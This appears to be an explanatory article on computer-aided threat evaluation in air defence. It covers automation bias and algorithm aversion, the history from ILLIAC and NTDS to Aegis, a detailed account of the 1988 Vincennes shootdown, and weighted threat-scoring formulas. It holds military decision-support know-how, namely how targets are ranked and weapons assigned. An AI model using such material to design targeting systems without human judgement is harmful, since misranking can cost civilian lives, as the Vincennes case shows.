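# AI-assisted threat ranking and automation bias in military command

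## What threat ranking is and how people come to over-trust it

Threat ranking, or threat evaluation, means judging which approaching aircraft, missiles, drones, vessels or computer intrusions are dangerous, and in what order a commander should deal with them. Computers have proposed such rankings since the 1950s, and AI systems now propose them in air, sea, land, space and cyber operations. When a person can accept or reject the proposal, the software is a decision aid, and its usefulness depends partly on how they use it. People sometimes follow a decision aid against the evidence in front of them, which in air defence can lead them to shoot down an airliner. They also sometimes overrule an aid that performs better than they do, which in air defence can let a missile through.

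In an invented example, an air defence post guards an airfield, a fuel depot and a harbour. Its screens show twelve tracks. A track is the system's record of one detected object, including its position, speed, course and assumed identity. Five tracks belong to friendly or civil flights. Nobody can account for the other seven, and the nearest of them, track 9, could be over the fuel depot in four minutes. The watch team has only four interceptor missiles ready, so even if every missile hits, three of the seven will go unengaged. Somebody has to choose which tracks to engage, and the software has already displayed a ranked list with track 9 at the top.

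### From detection to engagement

Track 9 began as a radar echo. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes how ground-based air defence processes such an object. Each sensor keeps its own version of the object, and sensor operators control what goes on to the next stage. Software then merges the versions into a single system track.

Identification comes next. The air picture manager, an operator, maintains the combined picture and can change a track's identity, aircraft type or group size. Software shows the manager any replies to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a radio query. Track 9 has not replied. It could be an attacker or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, so the manager leaves it as "unknown".

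Typically, only tracks labeled unknown or hostile go on to threat evaluation, where software ranks them from most to least dangerous. The ranking relies on those labels, so if someone has marked an airliner hostile, the software can rank it first even when its calculations are correct.

A further calculation, weapon assignment, proposes which weapon, if any, should engage which threat. In *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) use threat evaluation to set the order in which to neutralise the threats, and weapon assignment to pick the weapon for each. For track 9, the software proposes the missile battery nearest the depot.

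The list and the proposals reach the fire control operator, who in this arrangement makes the decision to shoot on the commander's behalf. If the operator agrees, an engagement order goes to the battery, sometimes after a warning that let the crew start tracking. The crew reports first whether it can comply, then when it is tracking and firing, and finally the result. These reports go back to the software and the operator while six tracks still need to be dealt with.

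How much the software does by itself is a design choice that can differ from step to step. Roux and van Vuuren borrow a scale of five modes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. In manual mode the person does everything. In advisory mode the computer suggests options and recommends one, but the person may pick another. In consensual mode the computer carries out its best option if the person agrees, and in monitored mode it does so unless the person vetoes it. In fully automated mode nobody intervenes. The difference between consent and veto matters most when time is short. If the operator is busy with something else, a monitored system will fire but a consensual one will not. South African doctrine, which was the setting for the review, requires the fire control operator to send each engagement order by hand. Warships often fully automate the same functions against missiles fired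 from a distance at the ship itself.

### Capability and intent

Threat ranking involves judging each track's capability to damage a defended asset, meaning the ship, base, city or network that the commander is protecting, and its intent to do so. Evidence of capability includes the size of the formation, its weapons and sensors, and its distance from the asset. For intent, analysts look at heading, speed and altitude relative to the asset, emissions from a fire-control radar, and manoeuvres that match a known form of attack or seem meant to shake off tracking. An armed bomber on its way home is capable of an attack but doesn't intend one, while a light aircraft whose pilot means to crash into a depot can do fairly little damage.

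Naeem and colleagues list speed as a cue for both judgements, so a scoring formula that adds the two together may count the same fact twice.

Roux and van Vuuren regard capability as fairly straightforward to assess and intent as often very subjective. They also cite three difficulties that the data-fusion researcher A. N. Steinberg identified in 2005, which apply to all of threat evaluation but seem to affect judgements of intent most. First, the relevant evidence may lie almost anywhere in space and time. To follow an aircraft, a computer needs only recent echoes from one patch of sky, because physics limits how far the aircraft can have moved. To work out why it is coming, the computer may need to know about a take-off two hours ago or a troop movement in another province. Second, nobody can list beforehand the kinds of evidence that might matter (a flight plan, a radio call, a public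 holiday), so the work resembles a detective's and is hard to reduce to a method. Third, there is no good causal model. Known physics connects an aircraft's position to its radar echo, but no comparable theory connects what a pilot wants to how the pilot flies. Minds differ, and nobody can measure directly what is in them. Track 9 is descending on a straight course towards the depot, which could mean an attack or a lost pilot looking for the airfield.

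### Several domains, one commander

Military writers call air, land, sea, space and, more recently, cyberspace "domains". Ranking "across domains" means putting threats from all of them before one commander. Suppose that while track 9 closes in, a small boat is fifteen minutes from the harbour, a column of vehicles is an hour from the airfield, someone is jamming satellite navigation, and an intruder has got into the network that carries the air picture. The aircraft, the boat and the vehicles can be roughly compared by time to arrival, but the intruder has no course or speed and might do harm in a second or in a month. Yet the intrusion could matter more than any aircraft if it lets an enemy alter the tracks on the screen. The commander has only a few minutes to consider all five problems, which is why software that merges them into one list is attractive.

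### Too much trust and too little

Nobody at the post can recompute the ranking in four minutes. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides how people use automation in situations like this, when it is too complex to understand completely. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. For example, an operator may trust the list but not have time to open it.

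Competing tasks and a good record can both lead people to over-trust automation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, as they do for most of a watch officer's day. It found this effect in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more errors of over-trust with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who use a reliable aid may therefore be less prepared when it fails.

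Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. An operator who reads "track 9, highest threat" and never opens the track's altitude history shows this bias, even if the software is right. Skitka, in *Automation*, distinguishes two errors that can result. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the operator engages track 9 although the display shows it climbing along an airline route. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the software leaves a slow, low-flying drone off the list and the team therefore overlooks it on the radar display.

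The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is better than the judgement used instead. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gives the example of a driver who loses twenty minutes in traffic. A driver who was following a hunch will probably shrug it off, but one who was following a satnav may become reluctant to use it again. In the paper's experiments, people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model perform, and therefore sometimes err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. An operator who remembers a recent false alarm may likewise distrust a later alarm that is correct.

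Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. To stay calibrated, trust has to change when the system's accuracy changes. For example, an operator who accepts the ranking in clear conditions but checks every line of it once jamming begins has calibrated trust, provided that jamming does make the ranking less accurate.

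### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose the operator follows the list and engages track 9, which turns out to be a lost private plane. Much current research would classify this as over-reliance based on the outcome alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In an aircraft identification task, Kahn and colleagues likewise coded every switch to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, though they counted only rounds in which people could have checked the answer by eye.

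The trouble is that a person who follows a good but imperfect aid will accept wrong advice from time to time, and may have no better policy. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a text that dates from the late 1980s, work through an example. An aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, with no ability to tell good from bad. Considering and rejecting advice uses up time, so after a rejection the user's own accuracy falls to 40%. The combined accuracy is

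0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55,

which is worse than the aid alone and worse than the user alone. Now let the user have some discernment, accepting 70% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad. Accuracy rises to 0.66, still short of the 0.70 that comes from accepting everything. On these figures the user would have to accept good advice and reject bad advice about 78% of the time each before picking and choosing paid off. That is a lot to ask of someone whose unaided judgement is the weaker of the two, unless the screen shows something that marks out the aid's mistakes.

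Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, begin from a related puzzle. Teams of people and AI often beat the people alone but lose to the AI alone, which suggests that the people followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, accepted wrong advice makes up the largest share, and the usual definition calls that over-reliance. The paper's remedy is to define reliance as a rate, the probability of following the machine when it disagrees with one's own view:

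γ = Pr(a = m | m ≠ h),

where a is the final decision, m the machine's recommendation and h the person's own. Over-reliance then means a γ above that of an ideally rational person with the same information, and under-reliance a γ below it. Following the machine at the right rate but on the wrong occasions is a separate fault, which the paper calls discrimination loss.

In a hypothetical case, an operator and the software disagree about whether 100 tracks are hostile or harmless, and the software is right about 80. If nothing on the screen reveals which 80, the best policy is to follow the software every time. The operator then gets 80 tracks right and accepts wrong advice on 20, none of which is over-reliance in this sense. A second operator tries to be selective and follows the software on 80 tracks picked more or less at random. This operator accepts wrong advice only 16 times, and so looks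 less biased by the usual count, but gets just 68 tracks right because of under-reliance. If a jamming warning instead appeared on exactly the 20 tracks where the software is wrong, a rational operator would follow the software on the other 80 and get all 100 right. The second operator's rate of following the software would then be correct, and all 32 errors would come from choosing the wrong tracks on which to follow it.

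In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 75%. Participants actually followed good advice or overrode bad advice in between 61.8% and 66.9% of trials, depending on how the experimenters presented the advice.

These sums treat all mistakes as equal, but in air defence some are worse than others. Suppose the software is right four times in five when it calls a track hostile, and shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting an attacker through. Firing then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for holding fire. With those stakes, the software's advice does not justify a shot, even though it would be worth following on accuracy alone, and spending a minute to check may be the best use of the time left.

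Evidence of bias therefore has to come from what the person could have known. Skitka applied this in an experiment with students on simulated flights. She told those who had an automated monitoring aid that it could err but that their gauges and other instruments could not. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, following it was a mistake given the information the students already had, however reliable the aid had been until then. They often made that mistake, though the group with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than the group without it. To show that the operator who fired on track 9 made the same mistake, an investigator would have to find something on the screen that contradicted the ranking and show that the operator had time to look at it.

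## The first computers that ranked threats, and the Vincennes shootdown, 1953 to 1988

One of the earliest computer programs for threat evaluation was written at the University of Illinois. In 1953 a researcher there, A. T. Nordsieck, proposed an air defence system for the US Navy in which machines would do the radar tracking. His laboratory expected this to produce so many tracks that another computer would have to help direct the weapons. The laboratory built a research model, Cornfield, in which a tracking computer passed its results to ILLIAC, the university's general-purpose machine, whose memory held just 1,024 words. In the summer of 1955 J. N. Snyder and L. D. Fosdick wrote a program that let ILLIAC evaluate threats, assign weapons and steer interceptors. War games with it began a year later.

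Murray (1957), in *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program*, explains how the program scored each hostile or unidentified aircraft. It combined the time since radar first saw the aircraft, its closeness to the nearest ship under protection, and the speed at which it was closing on that ship. Staff could add points if they knew something more, for example that one echo was really several aircraft. The score was a weighted sum:

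T = w₁t + w₂p + w₃v + h,

where t is the time, p the closeness, v the closing speed and h the staff's addition. Staff set the weights beforehand. When T reached a threshold, ILLIAC assigned a weapon.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 1 per minute, 0.2 per mile inside a 200-mile circle and 0.05 per knot, and that the threshold is 60. A bomber first detected 4 minutes ago, now 120 miles out and closing at 600 knots, scores 4 + 16 + 30 = 50. An unidentified airliner first detected 10 minutes ago, now 100 miles out and closing at 450 knots, scores 10 + 20 + 22.5 = 52.5. Three minutes later the airliner reaches 60 and gets an interceptor, while the bomber is only at 59. None of the three automatic terms measures the type of aircraft or its pilot's intent, so that knowledge had to come from the people who labelled the tracks and chose h.

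Once ILLIAC had paired a weapon with a target, it stopped scoring the target and could not undo the pairing without human help. An enemy could therefore draw an interceptor away with a decoy that flew in far enough to attract it and then turned aside. The program also considered only one target and one weapon at a time. In one of Murray's scenarios, it commits a fighter patrol to a lone aircraft in the north-east and leaves the patrol there when twelve more aircraft arrive from the north-west. Three of the twelve fly into the sector of a missile ship that can engage only two at once. A single intruder would have about a 5% chance of surviving the ship's three shots, but Murray put the chance that at least one of the three would get through at 25%.

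Even against one intruder, the staff had at least six jobs, such as noticing that an interception had failed and telling the computer to try again. Murray concluded that the program could do no better than the best manual system, although it did the arithmetic faster. He called the program a first demonstration of feasibility. He wanted later programs to need less help from staff but to remain under their command, because people would still be responsible for what the weapons did.

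### The Naval Tactical Data System

Warships of the early 1950s tracked aircraft by hand. Sailors read positions off radar screens, worked out courses and speeds, and wrote them in grease pencil on a transparent sheet, in mirror writing so that officers on the other side could read them. Boslaugh, a retired captain, recalls in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* that fleet exercises had shown this method could not cope with a massed attack by jets. He worked in the office that ran the Naval Tactical Data System, which the Navy developed to solve this problem.

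Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, outlined the Naval Tactical Data System in fifteen typed pages in 1955. According to Boslaugh, in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, it was to compute the relative threat of every hostile or unknown track, rank the threats, and recommend a weapon for the most dangerous ones, either a gun or missile system on a particular ship or a particular interceptor. Ships would share their tracks by radio so that they all saw the same picture, with lines on the screen joining weapons to targets. McNally asked for a capacity of 1,000 tracks, which the Navy later reduced to 250.

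McNally and his colleague Edward Svendsen wanted the computers to take over repetitive work and support the judgement of officers, who would keep the firing key. ILLIAC had a larger role in Cornfield, where it assigned weapons by itself unless someone stepped in.

Some officers still objected. In 1962 several men who were about to command new missile frigates came to the project office and said no computer would tell them what to do, let alone fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. They said they would go to sea with the system switched off. The project staff assured them that it was an aid to judgement and would never fire by itself, but did not mention that an officer who refused to use it would probably lose his command. In Boslaugh's account, the quarrel was about authority. The officers had not seen the system make mistakes, unlike the people in the algorithm aversion experiments, who had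 seen the forecasting model make them.

### What Aegis added

On the first ships with the Naval Tactical Data System, operators still picked radar echoes off the screen by hand. Aegis, the later combat system that the cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried in 1988, tracked aircraft automatically and sent the tracks to other ships. The crew could also give Aegis standing rules, known as doctrine, that applied to any track meeting certain conditions. One rule on *Vincennes* sent out identification friend or foe (IFF) queries every minute. Another labelled tracks as assumed enemies, but only if they were very high and faster than 1,150 knots, three times the speed of the airliner that the ship shot down.

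Some of the weapons were automated too. One of the ship's two close-in guns was in automatic mode that day, though with a hold on firing. To launch a long-range missile, several operators had to press buttons in the right order and someone with release authority had to turn a key. Operating practice determined how much a crew let Aegis do by itself, and analysts later compared that practice with the US Army's use of its Patriot missiles.

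### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The main official account of the shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, but not the airliner's flight recorders. The times below are UTC, three and a half hours behind Iranian time.

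On the morning of 3 July 1988, the crew of the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* saw armed Iranian boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship. *Vincennes* came to investigate, and at about 06:15 some of the boats fired on its helicopter. At 06:43 both warships opened fire on boats that their crews reported were approaching. During the fight *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters.

At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. *Vincennes* detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran. The identification supervisor checked a list of airline flights. The ship reported the aircraft to others as track 4474.

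At 06:48, the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, reported the same aircraft as track 4131. Aegis matched the two reports and replaced the number 4474 with 4131. The airliner was at 2,500 feet and climbing.

At 06:49, *Vincennes* sent its first warning, on the military distress frequency. A briefing for ships entering the Gulf had noted that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency.

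At 06:50, a warning went out on the international distress frequency to an "unknown aircraft", giving its course, speed and position. Meanwhile, the identification supervisor saw an IFF reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screens. The forward gun had just jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell about the combat information centre, the room from which the crew was fighting.

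At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the *Vincennes* crew told the task force commander that they would engage at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned back. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. He had no live data to check the identification. One officer in the centre stood up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers, who was occupied with the boats, raised a hand to show he had heard.

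**06:52.** When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar signals that an attacking fighter might give off. He had the ship's fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter might have detected that radar, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to do so.

At 06:53, *Sides* gave the last international warning. Aegis showed the aircraft at 11,000 feet and still climbing when it was 15 miles away. Soon after, Rogers heard that it was descending and gaining speed, and he decided to fire.

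Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

Fogarty's team counted nine warnings. None named the flight, and those on the military frequency eventually addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The pilots were busy with take-off and with talking to two air traffic control centres, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the distress frequency. Their failure to reply was therefore weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

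The other cues that counted against the aircraft were hardly stronger. It was a few miles off the centreline of its airway, but the airway was 20 miles wide. It was also flying straight at *Vincennes*, but an ordinary flight to Dubai would have flown roughly the same course, because the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centreline.

The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and had flown a patrol on each of the previous eight days, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iranian jets had taken off during a sea battle in April. But the airport also had ten civilian flights scheduled that Sunday. Military activity and civilian traffic both matter for estimating the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile, before considering evidence about a particular track. The gun battle gave the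 crew good grounds for raising their estimate, but a rule applied the label "assumed enemy" to every aircraft departing Iran, however likely it was to be hostile. The commander of US forces in the region, General George Crist, later ordered a correction to that rule.

### What the captain of *Sides* concluded

The crew on watch aboard *Sides* saw the aircraft climbing, and some took it for a commercial flight. One recalled that he and a colleague had reported this to their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. A witness recalled growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

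According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the captain of *Sides* rated the track a "non-threat" because of how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of suspicious radar signals, and precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. His reasons do not show that he had recognised an airliner, since most of them would also have fitted an F-14 that posed little danger to *Sides*. Fogarty did not record whether the captain assumed that *Vincennes* had a better picture. The timeline contains no message from *Sides* questioning the F-14 label, though *Vincennes* had by then taken tactical control of the frigate.

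### The climb that became a descent

The tapes show a continuous climb. Several members of the crew remembered something else:

| Distance from *Vincennes* | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The remembered altitudes are too high early on and too low later, so they show a descent when the aircraft was actually climbing. Other recollections were accurate. Some of the errors may come from readings after the shot. One controller remembered 7,800 feet at 6 miles, which was the altitude the system showed 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the aircraft fell.

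That cannot explain what Rogers heard before he fired. The main source was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who broke in on the command circuit whenever it was free. He feared that the surface fight was distracting his superiors, and by the end he was shouting. The circuit does not appear among those the ship was recording, so his words survive only in testimony. Fogarty concluded that his reports were right until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45, and wrong after that.

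A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was so sure of an F-14 attack that he unconsciously altered the data to fit it. Fogarty also considered simpler mistakes. The coordinator might have called out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his own display.

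Rogers had a different explanation, involving the abandoned track number and a second aircraft. Dotterway (1992) compared the tapes statistically with the crew's recollections in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, and found support for Rogers's explanation. The thesis gave stress less weight than Fogarty had.

The tapes also show a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman, which the British warship HMS *Manchester* reported at 06:51 under the airliner's old number, 4474. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then called up that number would have seen the strike aircraft's details. One fire-control operator did so for five seconds at 06:52, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Later that day *Vincennes* reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes show Flight 655 flying at about 385.

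The match suggests a mix-up, but the timing counts against that being the whole explanation. Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, which was before the altitude reports went wrong by Fogarty's account. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have used 4474. The tapes cannot settle whether anyone did, because they did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their consoles.

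### Whether the crew rejected the data or the design misled them

Aegis gave the crew correct data, but Rogers and his chief air-defence adviser appear not to have checked it themselves, which weakens the reading that the crew rejected it. Fogarty lent that reading some support when he wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system's information alone. But Rogers was watching the boats, and he usually got aircraft data from operators, who he said were better trained to read the display. His adviser had the rising altitude on the console directly in front of him and, in Crist's account, never checked it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

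His case meets the test because contrary evidence was on the screen and he had time for the glance needed to see it. He let a colleague's advice replace his own check, much as people with automation bias let a machine's advice replace theirs. The tactical information coordinator's identification of the aircraft is better evidence of rejection. After the Mode II reply, he queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, but he kept reporting an F-14.

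The other reading blames the design, and it has a strong case on the identification. The instrument that showed the Mode II reply picked up replies from a distance that the operator had to set by hand. When the supervisor selected the airliner, he left the distance set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away from there. Fogarty's team thought that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas had probably sent the reply, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying its signal to the ship. The supervisor trusted a genuine reading but attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Once "F-14" was on the large screens, the guess looked like an established fact to everyone who had not heard its source.

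The large screens could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. An officer had to read the altitude from a small readout, then look again to see whether the number was rising. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the large screen indicate "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended that the screen show altitude and that the IFF instrument follow the selected track automatically.

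Still, the altitude on the readout was correct, and no fault in the display explains why anyone announced a descent. The way the watch was organised helps explain why nobody caught the error. Rogers had assigned his trusted adviser to judge air threats for him, but the adviser also had to talk to the task force commander by radio. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence was inexperienced and worked mostly as a console operator. In the last minute he repeatedly pressed "engage" when the console was prompting him to select a weapon. Crist thought this arrangement had removed a second check on the reports.

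### Whether Aegis "correctly identified" an airliner

The U.S. Department of Defense report does not support the further claim, made in some later retellings, that Aegis had "correctly identified" Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew overruled it. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude correctly and recorded its Mode III code. These data were consistent with an airliner but did not rule out a fighter. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes, and the radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. The only identities in the system, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14", came from the crew. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

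The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked, and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified track much as he would an F-14. Yet Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Rogers had also held his fire once already, at 20 miles, when a cue he expected from an attacker was missing. Fogarty and Crist asked for research into how stress affects crews, and from 1990 the Navy also studied how its officers judge threats.

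## Scoring threats by the cues officers use, from 1990

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy researched stress through a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. According to Riffenburgh's *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (1991), an ocean systems centre in San Diego and a training centre in Orlando ran it jointly.

The researchers studied how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who direct the ship in combat together, judge a track. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite an analysis of how such officers use information to understand a situation. The officers matched events to something they had met before in 87% of cases and put together a new explanation in 12%. In simulated missions off a crowded coast, experienced officers confused track numbers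 such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether a track was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later.

The programme then built a prototype decision aid that included a list of tracks in priority order and a panel of evidence for and against a selected track being a threat. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison expected officers to check the list for tracks they had overlooked, and to open the evidence panel if they doubted a ranking.

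Eight expert teams each worked through four scenarios in a simulator, two with the aid and two without. At set moments the experimenters asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They also took timely defensive action against imminent threats more often. But Morrison and colleagues tested the whole display at once, so the gains may have come entirely from clearer track data rather than the priority list. Officers asked for a way to override the aid's priorities, and experienced personnel considered its ranking method too simple. That complaint led to a new series of studies on how officers rate air threats.

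### Eighteen cues, six of them critical

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise those studies. The participants were US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence jobs on Aegis ships. Between them they used 18 cues, but typically only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers gave a cue more weight the more often people used it and the earlier they turned to it. Six cues came out on top, in this order:

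1. origin, meaning the country the aircraft had probably come from
2. its reply to an IFF query
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a commercial air lane
6. electronic emissions, which can reveal what radar the aircraft carries

Speed, distance, heading and closest point of approach all ranked lower. The closest point of approach is the distance at which a track will pass the ship if both keep to their present courses. Most of the top six cues help identify an aircraft, while the lower four describe how it is moving.

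These weights measure which cues officers looked at, which may differ from the cues that best separate attackers from airliners. An officer may check origin first out of habit or because it is quick to read.

The officers seemed to start with a guess about the type of aircraft. Each guess came with a "template", which set the cues to check, the values to expect and a starting level of threat. Officers who thought they were looking at an airliner checked different cues from those who thought it was a military jet, though the two sets overlapped. The better an aircraft matched the expected values, the lower they rated its threat.

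### When the cues conflict

One unexpected value among the top six cues was often enough to change an officer's rating, even if everything else fitted. But the studies found no sign that officers gave up their original template. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they reconciled the data with the template, either by finding another cause or by guessing the pilot's intent. For instance, an officer who first took an aircraft for an airliner might decide that its IFF equipment had broken. This reasoning helps officers allow for faulty equipment, but it can also keep them from correcting a wrong first guess.

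Liebhaber and Feher turned the findings into an algorithm that rates each track from 1 to 7. It begins with the template's starting rating and adjusts it up or down for each of the six critical cues. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm stops if all six values are as expected. Otherwise, it lowers a separate measure of how well the template fits and checks the remaining cues until the fit is restored or the cues run out.

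The researchers concluded that officers do not simply add up evidence, because those who examined more cues did not give higher ratings. But this only rules out a sum in which every cue raises the threat rating. If some cues lower it, as they do in the algorithm, examining more cues need not produce a higher rating. The findings are therefore consistent with a weighted sum, provided that the starting level and the choice of cues depend on the type of aircraft.

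### Building a score

Most published scoring methods do not use templates. The designer chooses some cues, converts each to a number from 0 to 1, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. ILLIAC's formula in the 1950s was also a weighted sum, but it used unconverted values in minutes, miles and knots.

In a follow-up to their review, Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, describe several ways to do the conversion. One cue is the time an aircraft needs to reach the defended asset. The simplest estimate divides distance by speed, assuming that the aircraft flies straight there. A more cautious one assumes that it turns towards the asset as tightly as it can and then flies in as fast as possible. Either way, a shorter time earns a higher score. With an invented limit of 20 minutes, the urgency score could be

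u = 1 − t/20,

so an aircraft 2 minutes away scores 0.9, one 10 minutes away scores 0.5, and anything beyond 20 minutes scores 0.

For course, the designer can take the angle θ between the aircraft's heading and the direct line to the asset, and use its cosine. An aircraft flying straight at the asset scores 1, and one flying away scores 0. Another option is to score the closest point of approach. For an asset that stays still, this is

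d = r sin θ,

where r is the present distance. The two options can give quite different impressions. An aircraft heading 30 degrees off the direct line gets a cosine score of 0.87 at any distance. From 40 kilometres out it would miss the asset by 20 kilometres, but from 4 kilometres out it would miss by only 2.

Putting every cue on the same scale avoids wrongly combining different units, such as adding minutes to degrees, which Roux and van Vuuren consider a common mistake in military work. The cues can still differ in importance, so the designer has to choose weights.

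### How the weights change the order

Suppose two tracks have these scores:

| Cue | Track A | Track B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Course | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Lethality | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Track A will arrive sooner, while B is heading more directly for the asset and carries more dangerous weapons. If the weights for urgency, course and lethality are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67
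B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68

and B comes first. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 0.72 and B only 0.64, so A comes first. No fact about either track has changed. With lethality fixed at 0.2, the order switches when the weight on urgency passes about 0.51, and it is hard to imagine an officer who could say whether the right figure is 0.50 or 0.52.

The scales also affect the ranking. If the designer replaces the 20-minute limit with 40 minutes, A's urgency rises to 0.95 and B's to 0.75. This shrinks A's advantage in urgency from 0.4 to 0.2, so B comes first under both sets of weights. Changing the limit has much the same effect as reducing the weight on urgency, but somebody reviewing only the weights would miss it.

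A designer can test for this problem by recalculating the list with a range of plausible weights and limits. Some tracks will stay at the top every time, and an officer can rely on their position more than on the order of A and B. Air defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that a numerical rating suggests more precision than a judgement of threat can have. The officers preferred the labels "high", "medium" and "low", which would probably put A and B in the same group.

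Protecting several assets requires another set of weights. Roux and van Vuuren score each aircraft against each asset, multiply by the asset's priority and add:

Tⱼ = Σₖ VₖTⱼₖ,

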